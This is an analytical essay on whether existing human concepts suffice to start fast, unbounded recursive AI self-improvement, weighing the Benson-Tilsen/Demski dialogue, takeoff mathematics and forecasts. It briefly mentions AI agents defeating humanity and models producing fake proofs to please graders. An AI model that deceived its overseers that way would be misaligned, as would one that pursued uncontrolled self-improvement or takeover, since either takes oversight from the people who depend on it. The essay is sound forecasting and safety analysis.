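# Fast unbounded recursive self-improvement: whether existing human concepts are enough to start it

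## What the scenario claims

Fast unbounded recursive self-improvement (FURSI) is a scenario in which an AI system quickly becomes better at improving AI systems (itself or its successors) and keeps going far beyond its starting level. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has become a practical matter because AI companies now use AI in their own research, so a feedback loop of some sort already exists. People disagree about what is needed to start FURSI. Some think a system that can only use and combine existing human concepts could start it. Others think that someone, human or machine, must first come up with new ideas about intelligence itself. A concept here is any reusable unit of thought, such as "gradient descent" or "angular momentum", that applies to new cases and combines with other concepts.

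In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue from 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI, put numbers on the disagreement. Benson-Tilsen attributes to Demski, with the caveat "if I understand correctly", a probability of around 50% that "fast unbounded recursively self-improving general intelligence" will exist by 2029. Demski himself gives 60%, then 50%, and finally about 30%. Benson-Tilsen gives around 1% or 0.5% for the end of 2030. Some of the gap may come from wording, since they never settle on one name or test for what they are forecasting. Most of it can't, because a factor of thirty is a large difference and they agree on many of the facts. Both say that the language models of the time did poorly on novel problems and needed far more data than a person does.

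### Recursive, fast, unbounded

An improvement is recursive when it also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, contrasts this with ordinary self-improvement, in which an agent improves at a steady rate because its skill at improving itself never changes. The wiki counts human history as ordinary self-improvement, because people hand down knowledge and tools but still think with the brains that humans had fifty thousand years ago. That seems too strict, since writing, algebra and the computer each made people better at discovering things. A looser definition would count the last few centuries as a slow recursive process.

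"Fast" refers to how much calendar time the takeoff takes once the loop starts, not to how soon the loop starts. A takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) could begin in 2060 and last a week, or begin in 2027 and last thirty years. *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia-style entry, describes a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. Nobody has fixed a number that divides fast from slow. A takeoff of two or three years is hard to classify because it is soft by that entry's description but still very quick for a government trying to respond.

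In this debate, "unbounded" means that improvement does not level off near its starting point. It can't mean improvement without any limit, since every computer has finite matter and energy to work with. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, discusses the limits that computation places on the process. An AI system that made its developers ten times as productive and then stopped improving would be a huge commercial success, but it would not be FURSI.

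A process can be recursive, fast or unbounded without having the other two properties. A student who learns how to study gets better at learning, including at learning how to study, but the process takes years and levels off, so it is only recursive. Adding memory to an old laptop speeds it up in ten minutes, but only once, so the improvement is only fast. A program that prints the digits of pi is only unbounded, because it can continue for as long as it has electricity and storage, but it runs slowly and doesn't get better at its task.

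Self-improvement can be recursive without being both fast and unbounded. An optimising compiler is a program that translates source code into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. When it compiles its own source code, it quickly produces a faster compiler. Repeating the step brings no further gain, because the new compiler emits the same instructions as the old one, only sooner. The compiler is therefore a counterexample to the LessWrong wiki's claim that recursion makes each step yield exponentially more than the last. Chip design is also recursive, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's processors, but it is slower and has continued for decades, with each generation taking years.

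### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. If people build an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, it can also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines can design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

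Each machine can be better than its predecessor, as Good requires, without causing an explosion. If the first improvement has size 1, and each improvement makes possible a further one *k* times as large, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …. For *k* below 1, this total approaches 1/(1 − *k*), so it never passes 2 when *k* = 0.5 or 10 when *k* = 0.9. When *k* = 1.1, it passes 1,000 before the fiftieth round and grows without limit.

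In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise to fill the gap. His "proportionality thesis", also in Cunningham's collection, holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim that Good's reasoning doesn't settle. J. S. Hall argues that if humans can, given enough time, create an AI that equals them, that AI could create another of the same level. But Hall cautions that it doesn't follow that either the humans or the AI could keep improving without limit.

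Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, thinks the middle course is unlikely. The LessWrong wiki quotes him as saying that self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up", since a gentle climb would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In terms of the series, *k* would have to be almost exactly 1. The economist Robin Hanson expects mostly a slow accumulation of improvements with no sharp change. Yudkowsky's argument is good if *k* is constant, but weaker if *k* drifts down as the easy improvements run out or up as machines take over more of the work, because self-improvement can then stay between the two extremes for a long time.

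The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the "generation time" and makes it central to its analysis. Suppose each round doubles capability. If every round takes six months, capability quadruples each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before (six months, three months, six weeks and so on), infinitely many rounds fit inside a single year, and capability grows without limit as the end of that year approaches. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. In an intermediate case, which the paper considers neglected, rounds stay the same length but each multiplies capability by more than the last, by 2, then 4, then 8. Capability then grows faster than exponentially but remains finite on every date.

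According to the paper, a true singularity requires the generation time to approach zero rapidly, which is harder than recent economic models suggest. FURSI requires short rounds but not a singularity. However, a round of AI research includes experiments and training runs that take time no matter how clever the researcher is.

### Sixty years of definitions

Cunningham's survey, dated June 2026, sets out the wording of 28 publications from Good onwards. Most of the terms appear in only one publication. A few, including "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", came into common use, but writers use even these to mean quite different things.

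Some definitions describe a mechanism. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" (2007) is a system designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Others depend on what a system can build. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they wrote in June 2026 that the field had not reached that point. Still others describe the AI workforce. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) set their threshold at AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That comes to 900 researchers' worth of thinking for each person replaced. The threshold describes a starting position and includes no prediction about what follows.

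Economists tend to define the scenario by its economic effect and leave the cause open. William Nordhaus defines his "Singularity" as economic growth above 20% a year, and Davidson, in an earlier work, defines "explosive growth" as more than 30%. Paul Christiano (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) come closest to the distinction between exponential and singular growth. In their "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, while in their "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

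An event can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. For example, a laboratory might have a vastly superhuman system for a year before any growth statistic changed. Clark also distinguishes a "maximalist" sense of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can autonomously design its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun may be true in the prosaic sense without implying FURSI, since compounding productivity can be slow and can level off.

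A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, divides the idea differently, into an "easy" and a "hard" version. In the easy version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In the hard version, a system rebuilds itself on a more efficient design while keeping its memories and goals. FURSI could happen either way. Most of the argument over whether existing human concepts are enough concerns the easy version, in which the system has to do the work of human AI researchers. The dispute is over how much of that work consists of having new ideas.

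### How language models learn

The systems in question are mostly large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, nearly all written by people. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The model picks up whatever grasp it has of human concepts during this stage, which is called pretraining.

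Two further kinds of training follow. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network learns to imitate their preferences, and the developers use its scores to train the model towards answers people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic check. For example, given a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model might write out sixteen attempts, reasoning step by step in text before answering, and reach the right result in three of them. In the simplest version, the developers then train the model to produce more text like those three. Over many problems, this makes the model more likely to reason in ways that work. The written-out reasoning is called chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made models trained in this way widely known.

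Demski uses these stages to argue that the ceiling on what training can achieve has been rising. Imitating human text can take a model, at best, to what humans write in quantity. Human feedback can take it to what humans can recognise as good. Automatic checks can take it as far as anyone can devise a test, and tests can cover performance well above the human level. He notes that these are upper limits, which training may not reach. They also leave open whether a model gains new concepts, because training that selects successful reasoning might only be selecting good combinations of concepts the model already had.

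A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use what it reads or works out during a task, but it keeps none of it unless somebody saves the text or trains the model on it. A round of self-improvement therefore looks much like a round of ordinary AI research. The model proposes a change to the code, data or training method, runs small experiments, keeps what helps, and trains a successor that does the same. If a new concept is needed anywhere, it is most obviously needed in proposing the change.

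### Two claims and four views

The scenario contains two independent claims. The starting claim is that existing human concepts are enough to start recursive self-improvement. The runaway claim is that, once started, the self-improvement is fast and unbounded.

A single probability for the scenario doesn't show whether a person doubts that the loop will start or that it will run away once started. One person might give the loop a 90% chance of starting and a one-in-three chance of running away if it does, while another reverses those figures. Both arrive at 30%, but they would disagree about nearly every piece of evidence. Starting the loop is also less demanding than continuing it. A loop that begins by recombining known ideas might run out of useful combinations, or it might produce a system that can find the new concepts its makers lacked.

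Demski ends with a moderate yes to both claims. He imagines people using AI to search and combine all existing human ideas about intelligence, correctly but without creativity, and gives a 30% chance that they could then create strongly superhuman AI in a few more years. This is a weaker claim than one about a system working alone, because the humans involved may supply ideas of their own. Benson-Tilsen rejects the starting claim. He thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet. He grants that automation can speed up the search for them, but doubts it would do so by much more than a factor of two.

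A third group also expects language models to fall short, but thinks a different learning algorithm, closer to whatever the brain uses, would lead to a very fast takeoff once someone found it. The last group doubts that self-improvement would run away. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, for instance, describes the loop much as Good did, with each system designing a slightly better one, but questions whether an explosion has to follow.

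| View | Do existing concepts suffice to start the loop? | Does the loop then run fast and far? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing concepts are enough | Yes, if a system uses and combines them skilfully | Yes, or likely enough to plan for |
| Key ideas are still missing | No; several ideas about intelligence remain to be found | Not with present methods; open once the ideas exist |
| A new learning algorithm would bring a fast takeoff | No, at least not through language models | Yes, soon after someone finds the algorithm |
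| The loop would slow down | Perhaps; the view can grant this | No; returns shrink or bottlenecks hold it back |

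## The view that existing concepts are enough

Few people have written out a full defence of the claim that existing human concepts are enough to start FURSI. Benson-Tilsen reports encountering it in the form that the "convex hull" of existing concepts is enough. In geometry, the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Here it means everything a system can reach by blending ideas people already have.

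The best arguments for this view come from Demski's half of the 2025 dialogue and from LessWrong commenters. Together they supply five premises. Nobody has defended all five at once, and the view doesn't depend on every one of them. For example, if creativity mostly consists of combining old ideas, it matters less whether self-improvement requires new ones.

### 1. Powerful new concepts are rare, and books describe the existing ones

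This premise comes from a reader's comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay that Benson-Tilsen published in July 2023 under the name TsviBT. The reader used to think language models faced a big obstacle because they can't learn a new concept from a few examples and then use it widely, as people can. They changed their mind because people may be worse at this than they seem, needing weeks or months to absorb a new framework, and because concepts powerful enough to change practical reasoning everywhere are rare and spread slowly. They concluded that a model that skilfully uses the concepts in its training text should be able to start improving itself and get well past human ability.

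The rarity of new concepts gives the premise limited support. It suggests that most intellectual work uses old concepts, and AI research is a fair example, since gradient descent dates from the nineteenth century. But if self-improvement needs a new concept, rarity counts against this view, because it means a long wait for one.

The reader's fallback argument is that agents that learn concepts inefficiently could still get new ones by brute force. They could invent candidate concepts, run many simulations with them, check the simulations against reality, throw out whatever proves incoherent, and retrain themselves on the rest. In the comment, this happens after AI agents have already defeated humanity, so it describes how the loop might continue but doesn't help much to explain how it starts.

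Benson-Tilsen replies, "I don't think they're skilled users of existing concepts." Skilled use, for him, means finding new instances of an idea, reshaping it in the light of new facts, and seeing what fresh evidence implies for it. Sorting objects by whether they are red and smaller than a microwave would be too easy to qualify. He also regards the lack of new concepts as a symptom rather than an obstacle in itself, and illustrates the difference with data. A model that learns slowly needs more examples than a person does, and a rich company can supply them. But slow learning is also evidence that the model lacks whatever algorithms let people learn fast and have new ideas, and more examples don't supply those.

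Demski's experience partly supports this. In the dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he describes using a language model as an interactive textbook on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and finding no flaw in its explanations. When he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly unusual way, it made basic mistakes. Its proofs of new theorems usually assumed the conclusion, and newer models still made this error in ways that were harder to spot. He compares the models to students who have memorised the textbook without doing the exercises.

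Demski blames the training more than the concepts. Developers reward models for answering the question as asked, so a model that can't find a proof writes something that looks like one. If that is right, training for intellectual honesty would bring out skill that the model already has. He hadn't tried the category theory questions on reasoning models, though he had seen them write the same kind of bad proofs. These are also one person's impressions from mid-2025, and models have become much better at mathematics since then, so his impressions are now poor evidence that models can't use concepts skilfully. That progress doesn't answer the deeper part of Benson-Tilsen's reply, because a system could become very good at using known concepts and still lack the algorithms that produce new ones.

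### 2. Creativity is mostly the combination of old ideas

Another reader of the same essay denies that "novel concepts" are what matters. This reader says that intelligence mostly consists of combining concepts, and that very clever people think faster, hold more complexity in mind, have better building blocks (including blocks for making further blocks), and search more efficiently for the blocks a problem needs. The reader thinks current models have basically all the tools of a moderately smart person, but fall short because they seldom notice that they are doing a fake version of a task and don't pursue plans for long enough. The reader expects more varied training to fix both problems.

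Others share this view of human creativity. Goedecke describes having ideas as an ordinary, mostly unconscious process of recombining earlier ones, and concludes that training data limits people too. The software writer Jon Udell, whom Willison (2024) quotes, thinks there are very few genuinely novel ideas and that most creative acts recombine known ones. But he doesn't expect language models to produce those few novel ideas, and he values models as amplifiers of human creativity.

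If "combination" is defined broadly enough, the premise is true but almost uninformative. Every English novel is a combination of letters and punctuation, but a child who knows the alphabet still lacks most of what it takes to write *Middlemarch*. The hard part is finding the useful combinations. Suppose AI research uses 10,000 concepts. They form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. A laboratory that tested a million combinations a day would finish the pairs in fifty days, but the triples would take over 450 years. Inventions often combine more than three concepts, and it also matters how the concepts are combined.

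Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why greatness cannot be interpolated* makes the objection by arguing that creativity has structure, with intuition guiding it and the logic of the subject limiting what will fit. Luck plays a part, but the lucky accidents happen along "paths carved by understanding, not by chance". Benson-Tilsen gives an example of combination without understanding. A short program could take pairs of properties from a list and, for each pair, define a new kind of topological space in which any subset with the first property must also have the second. A list of 200 properties would produce nearly 40,000 definitions. Some would probably be new and useful, but Benson-Tilsen wouldn't be impressed by them.

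The reader who proposed the premise anticipated this and asked Benson-Tilsen whether efficient search was the part he thought was missing. Benson-Tilsen replied that comparing clever people with ordinary ones is the wrong way to find out what intelligence consists of, because it can only reveal what varies among people. He thinks nearly all children have nearly all of what matters, and use it to build their picture of the world from scratch. Similarly, comparing sprinters with joggers would reveal differences in muscle fibres and training, but might not reveal the importance of legs, which both groups have.

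Even if he is right about children, AI research may not need what they have. A system can search well within one field if it gets quick feedback, and a training run gives feedback in hours or days. That makes the combination view more plausible for AI research than for creativity in general, though it doesn't establish how many ideas, each building on the last, the search must find.

### 3. Training can take models past human performance

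Demski began with a simpler argument, that it would be an odd coincidence for progress to stop right at the human level. He rated OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) as writing at roughly an elementary-school level, GPT-2 (2019) at a middle-school level, GPT-3 (2020) at a high-school level, GPT-4 (2023) at an undergraduate level, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024) at a graduate level. If the trend continued, models would soon surpass the best people in every field. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen answered that these models learned from human-written text, so it would be no coincidence if they stalled within the human range. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

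Demski's fix is the series of rising ceilings, from imitation through human feedback to automatic checks. In practice, human feedback falls short of its ceiling, because the network that stands in for human judges copies them imperfectly and the judges often work in a hurry. Automatic checks don't need human judges. A chess program can play far better than its programmer, because the programmer only has to know who won. Demski expects some of what a model learns on checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that nobody can check.

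The highest ceiling on what a model could reach without a new idea from outside is the deductive closure of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of things people already know. An attendee called TJ proposed it at the live discussion that preceded the written dialogue. Suppose one paper proves that a training method works whenever a certain quantity stays small, and another, from a different field, describes a type of network that keeps it small. It follows that the method works for that type of network, even if nobody has read both papers. A model that had memorised both could draw that conclusion in its chain of thought, then use it as a premise for further conclusions. Demski thinks a system that could do this across all of human knowledge would beat every expert on questions that depend on expertise.

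He then adds induction. In the "connect-the-dots" experiment, language models inferred a hidden rule from scattered examples of its effects, and Demski takes this as a sign that models can generalise as well as deduce. Write *K* for present human knowledge, D(*K*) for everything that follows from it, and I(*K*) for *K* together with every generalisation that it supports. The "inductive closure" is what the following series builds up to:

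*K*₁ = D(*K*), *K*₂ = D(I(*K*₁)), *K*₃ = D(I(*K*₂)), and so on.

Each round of induction adds new premises, and the next round of deduction derives their consequences. A concept such as energy could enter this way, as a quantity found to stay constant across many separate observations. The inductive closure therefore contains more than the word "combination" suggests, perhaps including some of what Benson-Tilsen would call new concepts.

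The deductive closure is also more reliable than the inductive one, because valid deduction never leads from truths to a falsehood, while induction often does. If a conclusion rests on ten independent generalisations, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Somebody must therefore test the generalisations as they accumulate, which takes time and equipment. No system could derive everything in the deductive closure either, because even a few axioms have infinitely many consequences, most of them dull. A closure limits what a system could reach in principle, but the part it would actually reach again depends on search.

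Benson-Tilsen objects that benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) mostly consist of short tasks with a clear measure of success, and that the tasks within each set are similar. Training on them could make a model far better than humans at such tasks but hardly improve it at long, vague, unusual ones, including coming up with really new ideas. Demski answers that reaching a high enough score may require the missing ability. He imagines models under constant pressure to prove harder theorems. They improve for a while by picking up tactics, but at some point they can only get better by inventing abstractions on the fly to suit each problem. This is a good answer to the claim that models learn nothing deep from testable tasks, but it also weakens the case that existing concepts are enough, since a model that invents abstractions has stopped relying on existing concepts.

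### 4. AI research lacks implementation more than ideas

Demski's closing argument depends least on models' ability to invent. He thinks AI research has suffered from a "massive idea-to-implementation bottleneck". In cognitive architecture, the attempt to design the overall structure of a mind, a professor may have a vision that takes thirty years and several generations of graduate students to build. If it took three weeks instead, the work would go about 500 times faster. Researchers could then try all the untried ideas and learn sooner which ones were wrong. Demski also thinks the field has failed for more than fifty years to combine the insights of separate papers in one system. Even if models became no more than an "ever-more-perfect sponge" for human knowledge, he would expect a burst of progress once every good idea could be used at the same time.

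Benson-Tilsen has some arithmetic against this. Suppose a piece of work has three parts, which take 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. If AI cuts the largest part to 1% of the original total, the whole takes 51% as long, so the work goes nearly twice as fast. Cutting the same part again to 0.1% achieves almost nothing. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

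1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. That limit is 2 when implementation takes half the time, 10 when it takes nine-tenths, and 100 when it takes 99%. For Demski's professor, implementation takes nearly all the time. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI research as a whole is different, because the ideas it needs don't arrive ten times faster when researchers have ten times as much free time. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also accepts that coding assistants are making formidable technical problems approachable, but denies that self-improvement will lead to a fast takeoff.

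Demski disputes the comparison with rare strokes of genius. In his experience, a few small improvements can often make an ordinary algorithm 10 or 100 times faster, and he asks why AI should be different. He expects a field to move quickly if nobody has yet optimised it thoroughly, if related technologies keep improving, and if researchers can tell at once whether a change worked. He thinks the first and third conditions hold for research on AI capabilities. The formula also treats the shares as fixed, but faster trials can improve the ideas themselves. A researcher who sees ten results in a week will probably guess better the next week than one who waits a year for each result. Neither man offers data on how much better those guesses would be.

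The probability that Demski attaches to this argument is easy to misread because he uses the figure of 30% twice. He first gives it for an intelligence explosion before 2030, having lowered his estimate from 50% after going through the likely steps year by year. Developers had made two big changes to their training methods, human feedback in late 2022 and verifiable rewards in 2024, so he expected only one or two more before AI assistants became good enough to speed up the next. An explosion before 2030 then required either that one or two changes were enough, or that scale alone was enough before developers ran out of money for ever larger training runs around 2028. If training runs grew 568-fold over five years and nothing else changed, he wouldn't put the probability of superintelligence by 2030 above 10%.

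The other 30% is Demski's estimate for people who use AI to combine all existing ideas about intelligence, and it is conditional. He assumes that by about mid-2027, programming and mathematics with AI help "mostly 'just work'", AI combines the ideas correctly, and turning an idea into working code takes little effort. Unless these conditions are certain, the overall chance of reaching that outcome by this route is lower than 30%. If they had a 70% chance of being met, for example, it would be 21%. The conditional estimate also has no 2030 deadline.

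Both forms of the argument rely on people to pick the problems, judge the results, and use the hours they save to think up the next approach. Success would therefore not prove the claim about the convex hull. Near the end, Demski also concedes that, on some definitions of "creative", the coming wave of AI-assisted innovation would not happen unless models were already a little creative. He had wanted to argue that the wave would make models creative even if they weren't yet.

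### 5. Models lack reliability over long tasks, and have creativity enough

Another LessWrong commenter, who has been testing models since GPT-4, thinks they have plenty of creativity but don't use it reliably. They don't dependably combine steps, check them and back out of mistakes, so errors pile up over a long task until the work is worthless. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, has a 37% chance of finishing a hundred steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has a 90% chance of finishing a hundred steps and a 37% chance of finishing a thousand. If the commenter is right, a modest improvement in care would make a model useful for much longer projects, without any new ideas. The commenter calls the unreliability a problem of upbringing, because models' written-out reasoning seems aimed at pleasing somebody, whereas a good mathematician forgets about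 the teacher and tries to get the answer right. Demski explains the bad proofs in a similar way.

The commenter's evidence comes from their own experience with GPT-4. It correctly identified 200 lines of unusual code, with the comments removed, as a non-standard kind of neural network. It also remixed short graphics programs in ways the commenter wouldn't have thought of. The other person in the exchange replied that none of this came near a stroke of genius, and that they were supposed to be discussing new ideas about minds. Another of the commenter's trials is harder to reconcile with the view that existing concepts are enough. They tried to keep the graphics programs evolving by repeating the remixing step by hand, but the results soon stopped getting more interesting. Since someone supervised every round, a shortage of new ideas seems a likelier explanation than accumulated error.

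Cole Wyeth, commenting on the dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Demski, draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude made terrible decisions when it ran a small vending business, and it played Pokémon badly. Wyeth suspects that a system that loses its way like this lacks some of the skills behind original thought, above all the ability to avoid fooling itself. He said he would change his mind if models could handle realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours.

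Models have since come close to passing that test and may have passed it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours. People can dispute whether those tasks are realistic in Wyeth's sense, and success half the time is a low standard for unsupervised research. Still, reliability has improved a great deal without any obvious revolution in ideas, as we would expect if the commenter's diagnosis is right.

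The gain is weaker evidence that creativity was there all along. Benson-Tilsen had already said that he expected further reinforcement learning to make models better at acting in the world, and that he wouldn't be very surprised if they managed vending machines. He doesn't think such work requires new concepts. Success at longer tasks is therefore evidence against Wyeth's doubts but not against Benson-Tilsen's.

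### BabyLM and human-scale data

All five premises would be easier to believe if the gap between models and people came only from how developers happen to train models. Demski used to think that models needed so much data because their basic design, the transformer, couldn't represent human concepts, so they had to memorise many cases where a person would learn one generalisation. That theory implied that no transformer could reach GPT-2's competence on a human-sized amount of text. The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from, and its larger text-only track allows 100 million words. According to Demski, entrants reached GPT-2's competence with some changes to the design and more passes over the same text, and he gave up the theory.

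Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded: "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" GPT-2 was four years older than GPT-4 and far weaker. Demski replied that the entrants had small budgets, and that a larger effort might match or exceed GPT-4 with the same amount of text. Even without that extrapolation, the result shows that transformers can acquire fairly fluent English from a human-sized sample. But fluency may require much less text than understanding, so a good fluency score doesn't show how much text understanding would require.

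In the comments on his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen proposed a stricter test, predicting that for the next few years no model would match the leading ones of the day with 300 times less training data. He would exclude a small model that learned from the internal workings of a large one, since the large one had already been trained on the data. A twentyfold reduction wouldn't greatly surprise him, because the usual training text contains so much rubbish. For a model trained on ten trillion words, 300 times less is about 33 billion, which is still over 300 times the BabyLM limit. The competition therefore allows far less data than his test but demands much less of a model's performance, so success at one implies little about the other.

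He regards the matter as something of a sideline. A model with GPT-4's abilities that had read only ten times as much as a well-read person would confuse him and probably shorten his timelines somewhat. He says they would really shorten if models created interesting concepts of their own.

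## The view that key ideas are still missing

Benson-Tilsen has given the fullest defence of the view that someone must find new ideas about intelligence before FURSI can start. According to the podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project. He hopes that genetic engineering can produce people clever enough to make AI safe. Those people would take decades to be born and grow up, so he has a practical interest in whether advanced AI is that far away.

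His 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, calls the position "conceptual AGI". By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system that changes the world as humanity has, by figuring out how to figure things out and using the results to make powerful things. He expects humanity to build the first AGI by combining some set of significant ideas, such as gradient descent, search and probability distributions. Such ideas come mostly from rare thinkers, and many have to be found in order because later ones build on earlier ones.

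Stated like that, the position is compatible with existing concepts being enough, since people might already have the whole set, as Benson-Tilsen himself says. He separately claims that they don't have it, though "not super strongly".

### From missing ideas to a forecast

In the dialogue with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. Silicon doesn't contain them by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge, so general intelligence is probably a long way off unless there is evidence to the contrary. He sees no strong evidence that people have found all or most of the ideas. He concludes that forecasters know little about the date and should therefore spread their probability over decades, although language models should bring it somewhat closer.

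Demski agrees that ideas are necessary but expects them to be much easier to find. He also accepts the comparison with steel, and adds that bridges become far more likely once people are trying to build them. But he denies that the comparison implies a distant date, because the same reasoning would have made bridges look far off. A commenter saw no problem with that, since bridges *were* far off for most of the time before any existed. Demski answered that simple bridges were never far off once there were humans. If we start from loose matter, nearly everything in a modern city looks extremely improbable. To learn anything about AI from that starting point, we would first have to take account of intelligent life, the industrial revolution and decades of computing.

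Benson-Tilsen replied that he had never imagined the beams assembling themselves, and that even a person with plenty of steel needs to understand something about loads. This repairs the comparison, but it makes the distance to general intelligence depend on how much researchers already understand, which is the point in dispute. Demski compares researchers to an architect who throws so many beams into a river that the pile sticks out of the water and people can drive across, with no guarantee of safety. He suggests that Benson-Tilsen sees them more as bridge-builders without even an intuitive grasp of gravity. Benson-Tilsen broadly accepts this, and thinks Demski's pile would collapse under the first truck.

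The 2023 essay quotes Carl Shulman, who argues that the computing power used for AI is growing much faster than it used to, so the chance of success in any given year is unusually high. Benson-Tilsen thinks this argument works only if every necessary input is growing, and original thinking about intelligence is growing much more slowly. Shulman also argues that enough computing power would eventually let researchers find general intelligence by simulating evolution. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but expects the first attempts to produce basically nothing, because the shortcuts that made the simulation feasible would probably also block some of the ways it could have progressed.

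For turning missing ideas into dates, he suggests a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for *k* events that happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* per year. The chance that all *k* have happened within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*λt*) × [1 + *λt* + (*λt*)²/2! + … + (*λt*)^(*k*−1)/(*k* − 1)!].

Suppose researchers find one key idea per decade on average. If one idea is missing, the chance of finding it within five years is 39%. If two are missing, the chance of finding both in that time is 9%, and for three it is 1.4%. The forecast for three missing ideas is also spread out, with a median wait of 27 years, a one-in-ten chance of waiting less than 11 years, and a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 53.

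The example also shows how two people can agree on most of the facts and still give estimates that differ by a factor of thirty. The formula gives roughly Demski's 30% if one idea is missing and roughly Benson-Tilsen's 1% if three are. The result also depends heavily on the rate of discovery. If AI tools doubled that rate, which is about as much as Benson-Tilsen thinks likely, the five-year chance of finding three ideas would rise from 1.4% to 8%.

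Benson-Tilsen finds the shape of Demski's forecast as puzzling as its high probabilities. Demski's probability for each year drops sharply after 2030, whereas Benson-Tilsen expects delays and follow-up discoveries to make any decline gradual. Demski attributes the drop to the funding limit he expects around 2028. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, that will also count against the present approach. These are good reasons for a drop, but they don't show that the probability before 2030 should be high.

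### The missing update

Demski's main evidence that the field already has many of the ideas is that he can talk to his computer as he would to a person. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people concluded from such behaviour that language models are more generally intelligent than expected, but should also have concluded that the behaviour requires less general intelligence than expected. Benson-Tilsen calls this second conclusion the "missing update".

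Fluent conversation can be much weaker evidence that a language model contains the core algorithms of intelligence if imitating text often produces fluency without them. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that a model contains these algorithms, and thinks fluent conversation is 90% likely if it does and 5% likely if it doesn't. Seeing the model converse fluently should raise their 5% to 49%. But if they learn that imitating an internet's worth of text produces fluency 60% of the time even without those algorithms, the same conversation should raise the 5% only to 7%.

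A person who talks sensibly about category theory can usually also recognise a familiar structure in a new setting, or alter a definition and sense what would follow. Benson-Tilsen thinks we can't infer the same about language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by data.

Demski agrees that something surprising happened, because he had expected this level of fluency to come with much more "actual understanding". But he takes seriously the possibility that he was wrong only about the timing and that the understanding will come later. The first aeroplanes, similarly, were poor examples of what aeroplanes would become.

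Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also disagree about what the trend means. Demski compares progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam. The water was recently an inch deep and is now several feet deep, so he worries that it will soon overflow. Benson-Tilsen replies that the rise came from the use of human text, which he compares to opening another dam upstream. That dam is now fully open, he argues, so it can't accelerate progress further. Demski thinks that many of the gains from human text have yet to arrive and may make it possible to automate the combination and use of human research.

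Benson-Tilsen prefers a comparison with horse-drawn carriages. If the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, it doesn't follow that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. People later built far more powerful vehicles, but they needed several new technologies. Similarly, AI's abilities might keep rising smoothly only because researchers keep finding new ideas as the old ones run out.

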